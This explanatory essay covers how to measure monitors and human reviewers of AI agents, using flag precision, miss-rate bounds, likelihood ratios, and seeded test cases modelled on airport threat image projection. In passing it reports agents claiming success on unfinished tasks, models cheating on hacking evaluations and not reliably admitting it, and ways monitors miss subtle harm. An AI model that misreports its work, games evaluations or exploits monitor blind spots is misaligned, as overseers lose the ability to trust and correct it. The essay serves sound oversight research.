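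A falling flag rate is also ambiguous. Agents may be behaving better, or a software update may have changed the transcript format and hidden the agents' commands from the monitor.

Two monitors with the same flag rate can miss very different numbers of cases. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compares ways to detect "false success", in which an agent reports that it has finished a task when it hasn't. When each method flagged 10% of runs, a small statistical program caught 72% of the false successes and the best AI judge caught 13%. Flagging runs at random would have caught 10%, which is within the margin of error of the judge's result.

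Precision doesn't measure misses either, because it covers only flagged cases. In *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), a language model labelled job advertisements that offered remote work. It caught short advertisements that mentioned remote work at the top but missed long ones that mentioned it only once. Long advertisements tended to be for better-paid jobs, so a study of pay could produce wrong results even if every advertisement the model labelled did offer remote work. A monitor of AI agents might similarly miss harmful steps in long runs, and checking its flags would not reveal this.

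### A test in four steps

A more reliable test has four steps:

1. Review a random sample of flagged cases to estimate precision.
2. Review a random sample of unflagged cases to estimate how many real cases the monitor misses.
3. Use both results to estimate the likelihood ratio for each type of flag.
4. Check whether anyone makes a different decision because of the flag.

Suppose a monitor flags 10,000 of a million runs. Reviewers examine 500 of the flagged runs and find 50 harmful, so precision is about 10% and the monitor has caught about 1,000 harmful runs. They then examine 3,000 of the 990,000 unflagged runs and find none harmful.

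If a share q of unflagged runs were harmful, the chance of finding none in a random sample of n would be (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for q gives the upper limit at 95% confidence, which is approximately

q = 3 / n

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who have yet to see a particular complication. For 3,000 runs, the limit is 0.1%, so up to about 990 of the 990,000 unflagged runs could still be harmful, almost as many as the monitor caught. To lower the limit to 100 harmful runs, reviewers would have to examine nearly 30,000 unflagged runs and find no harm in any. At five minutes each, that would take about 2,500 hours.

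The rule assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful run they read. If they recognise only a share s, the limit rises to 3 / (n × s). If they recognise 80%, the clean sample of 3,000 would be consistent with up to about 1,240 harmful runs.

A classifier's false negative rate is the share of real cases it misses, which is easily confused with the share of unflagged items that are real. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) checked a classifier that flags posts in which AI agents reveal details about their owners. Of 600 flagged posts, 463 (77%) were real disclosures. Of 361 unflagged posts, 6 (1.7%) were real disclosures, and the paper calls this 1.7% the false negative rate. The actual false negative rate also depends on the share of posts flagged. At these percentages, a classifier that flagged half of all posts would miss about 2% of real disclosures, and one that flagged 5% would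 miss about 29%.

### Likelihood ratios for each type of flag

In the example of a million runs, the monitor's true positive rate is between 50% and 100%, and its false positive rate is about 0.9%, so the likelihood ratio is between about 56 and 111. The flag is clearly informative, even though the audit can't rule out that the monitor misses half of all harmful runs.

In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) made such estimates for AI scanners that read transcripts and flag flaws in tests of AI agents. They aimed to grade 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark. Because this covered a larger share of the flagged transcripts than of the unflagged ones, they weighted each graded transcript by the number it represented. One scanner, which looked for tests in which the agent could obtain the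 answer without doing the task, caught 52 of the 62 cases that graders confirmed, or 84%. Weighting lowered its estimated true positive rate to 70%.

The table shows four of the other results. The likelihood ratios follow from the two rates beside them.

| Flaw | Scanner's model | True positive rate | False positive rate | Likelihood ratio | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer easy to guess | GPT-5.4 | 93% | 14% | 6.6 | 62% |
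| Tools that don't work | GPT-5.4 | 74% | 11% | 6.7 | 16% |
| Unclear answer format | GPT-5.4 | 25% | 3% | 8 | 37% |
| Tools that don't work | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17% | 8% | 2 | 12% |

The first two flags are about equally informative, but their precision differs greatly because guessable answers were much more common than broken tools. Ranking the flags by precision would wrongly make the second look far worse. The third flag has the highest likelihood ratio but misses three-quarters of cases. The fourth may carry no information, since graders confirmed only ten cases of broken tools and the scanner's true positive rate could be anywhere from 0% to 46%. The graders could also see the scanners' output, which may have influenced them.

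### Does the flag change a decision?

A flag can carry information and still not justify a review on its own. If one run in 100,000 is harmful, a flag with a likelihood ratio of 50 raises the probability of harm to 0.05%. That is below the 0.11% cut-off calculated earlier for a harm 1,000 times as great as the burden of a review.

A flag can also be redundant when another flag is present. Suppose one flag marks runs that read passwords and another marks runs that send data outside the company. If, among runs with the second flag, the password flag appears on 90% of the harmful ones and 90% of the harmless ones, it adds nothing for a reviewer who has seen the second flag.

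Where the stakes are low, a company can test whether a flag affects reviewers' decisions by hiding it in a random half of cases. If reviewers stop the same shares of harmful and harmless runs with and without the flag, it isn't improving their decisions. They may be ignoring it or may already have the information it carries.

### Threat image projection

Random samples contain few real cases, so they provide little information about how often reviewers miss one. Airports deal with this through threat image projection, in which software inserts stored X-ray images of guns, bombs and knives into the images of passengers' bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns immediately whether it was fake. If it was, the screener examines the bag's image again without it; otherwise, staff inspect the bag. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*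 (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) explains that a message also appears when a screener fails to spot a fake threat within a set time.

The software records the share of fakes that each screener finds. At many airports, EU rules require those who score too low to take more training and pass a test before they return to screening.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed about 1.2 million fake threat images shown to 728 screeners at one airport, where the software added a fake to 2.9% of bags. They found that about 100 fakes per screener were enough for a rough comparison of screeners, but decisions about individuals, such as who needs more training, required more. The number needed for a rough comparison rose from 93 to 189 over four years because average scores increased, leaving less room for screeners to differ. Screeners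 may have become more skilful or learned to recognise the fakes. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest fakes when the average score approaches 90%.

A company could seed test cases among its reviewers' flags in the same way. At five minutes each, 100 cases would take one reviewer more than eight hours. If the company only wants to know how its team performs as a whole, it can divide the cases among all its reviewers. If they catch 80, the team's true catch rate is probably between about 72% and 88%.

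### Do seeded cases keep reviewers attentive?

Fake threats also make threats less rare, which should weaken the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* tested this with students who searched for a letter that appeared in 10% of ordinary trials. Adding 50 trials with known targets to 250 ordinary ones helped the students find more of the rare targets without increasing false alarms.

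The benefit did not extend to different targets. When students searched for both Ts and Os but all the known targets were one letter, they got no better at finding the other. If a company planted only stolen passwords as tests, its reviewers might become more alert to theft but not to sabotage.

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* gives a less favourable result. It compared two readers per image with one reader whose workload was kept equal by adding many images with known targets. These additions raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. Readers then found more real targets but also raised more false alarms, and the study found no convincing evidence that they had become better at distinguishing images with targets from those without. Both studies used simple artificial images, so their results may not carry over to transcripts. For now, seeded cases are easier to justify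 as a measurement tool than as a way to keep reviewers attentive.

### Seeds must resemble real cases

If reviewers can tell that a seeded case is fake, their score will be too high. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), screeners judged that 34% of a sample of fakes had visible faults or showed implausible situations, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. But the visible faults may not matter much. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) found in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that fakes were easier to spot when they lay at an odd angle to the other items. They estimate that without this fault, screeners at the airport would have missed 12.8% of fakes instead of 11.7%.

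Buser and colleagues compared screeners' scores on fake items with the results of covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who found more fakes were also more likely to find the real items. But screeners as a group found only 79% of the real items, a smaller share than of the fakes. Scores on seeded cases are therefore better for comparing reviewers or following trends than for estimating how many real cases reviewers catch.

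Covert tests can also be too easy. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), testimony from the US Congress's audit agency, reports that the Transportation Security Administration's own covert tests probably overstated how well its screeners performed. An independent contractor's tests had revealed the problem.

Realistic seeds are also hard to make for AI monitors. While developing their scanners, Mohl and colleagues gave agents the solutions to some tasks, but the agents often did the work honestly anyway. When the researchers told agents to reveal that they had the solution, the scanners flagged almost every case, but those cases were much less realistic.

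Each seeded case should also be paired with a harmless version. *trajectory-judge* (2026) tested an AI judge that saw only the outcome of an agent's run. For 200 seeded faults, the judge received the same material as for the original run without the fault. It still flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on the type, and it flagged the faultless originals just as often. Based on the true positive rate alone, the judge would have appeared to detect faults it couldn't see.

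*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a monitor that the AI Security Institute (AISI) uses to read transcripts of hacking tests and flag models that break the rules, for example by searching the internet for solutions. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false positives, then estimated its miss rate on real cases of cheating that people had found by hand.

This avoids artificial seeds, but the examples include only cheating that people noticed. Suppose 60% of cheating is obvious and 40% is subtle, and the monitor misses 5% of the obvious cases and half of the subtle ones. If people had found only obvious cases, the estimated miss rate would be 5%, but the true rate would be 23%. AISI therefore treats its figures for cheating as lower bounds. It can't find the remaining cases by asking the models, because they didn't reliably admit to cheating.

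### Testing the monitor and the reviewer separately

Suppose a company seeds 100 harmful runs and its staff stop only 27. The monitor may have flagged 90 of the 100 runs and reviewers recognised 30% of those as harmful, or it may have flagged 30 and reviewers recognised 90%. The company would gain little from a better monitor in the first case or from more attentive reviewers in the second.

The company can distinguish the two by recording which seeded runs the monitor flagged. It should also put some seeded runs directly into the reviewers' queue, because if the monitor misses most of them, too few will reach the reviewers to measure their performance. Some of the seeded runs in the queue should be harmless, since otherwise a reviewer who stopped everything would get a perfect score.

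Good results for each part don't guarantee that the whole system works. In 2015, undercover teams got weapons or explosive materials past US airport screening 95% of the time, according to Good Morning America. GAO's *Aviation Security*, a September 2016 report, describes government tests in April and May 2015 in which the testers hid the items on their bodies. Even a screener who spotted every fake in X-rays of bags could not have seen them. Some seeded runs should therefore go through the entire process, including the kinds of traffic that monitors only sample.

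### Narrowing, splitting, logging or removing a flag

Suppose a flag on every file deletion by an AI agent produces 10,000 flags a month, of which 10 are real. The company has several options:

- **Narrow it.** If the company flags only deletions outside the agent's own project, it might get 400 flags, 9 of them real. At five minutes each, review time would fall from 833 hours to 33. This works only if some feature separates real cases from harmless ones. Ignoring half of the deletions at random would halve the work but leave precision at 0.1%.
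- **Split it by severity.** Deletions of files without a backup could go to a reviewer immediately, and the rest could wait. This suits a flag that covers both serious and trivial harm.
- **Turn it into a searchable log.** The software would record deletions without alerting anyone, and investigators could look them up after a more serious flag. This suits events that are useful as context but seldom justify a review by themselves.
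- **Remove it.** This makes sense if the flag neither changes decisions nor helps investigations.

Before removing a flag, the company can let the monitor keep raising it for a few months without showing it to reviewers. Auditors then check a sample of the hidden flags for harm that nothing else caught. If they find none in 1,000 of a month's 10,000 hidden flags, the month could still contain up to about 30 such harms, three times as many as the flag ever found. A clean sample is therefore weak evidence that it is safe to remove a flag with so few real cases.

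Seeded cases can provide stronger evidence. The company could stage 100 harmful deletions in a copy of its systems and see whether its other flags and automatic blocks catch them. It could also measure whether reviewers now catch more seeded cases among the remaining flags. If they don't, removing the flag has saved time but hasn't made reviewers more accurate. The company should decide in advance which results would make it restore the flag. It should also repeat the test when it adopts a new model, because the new model may make mistakes that only the removed flag would catch.
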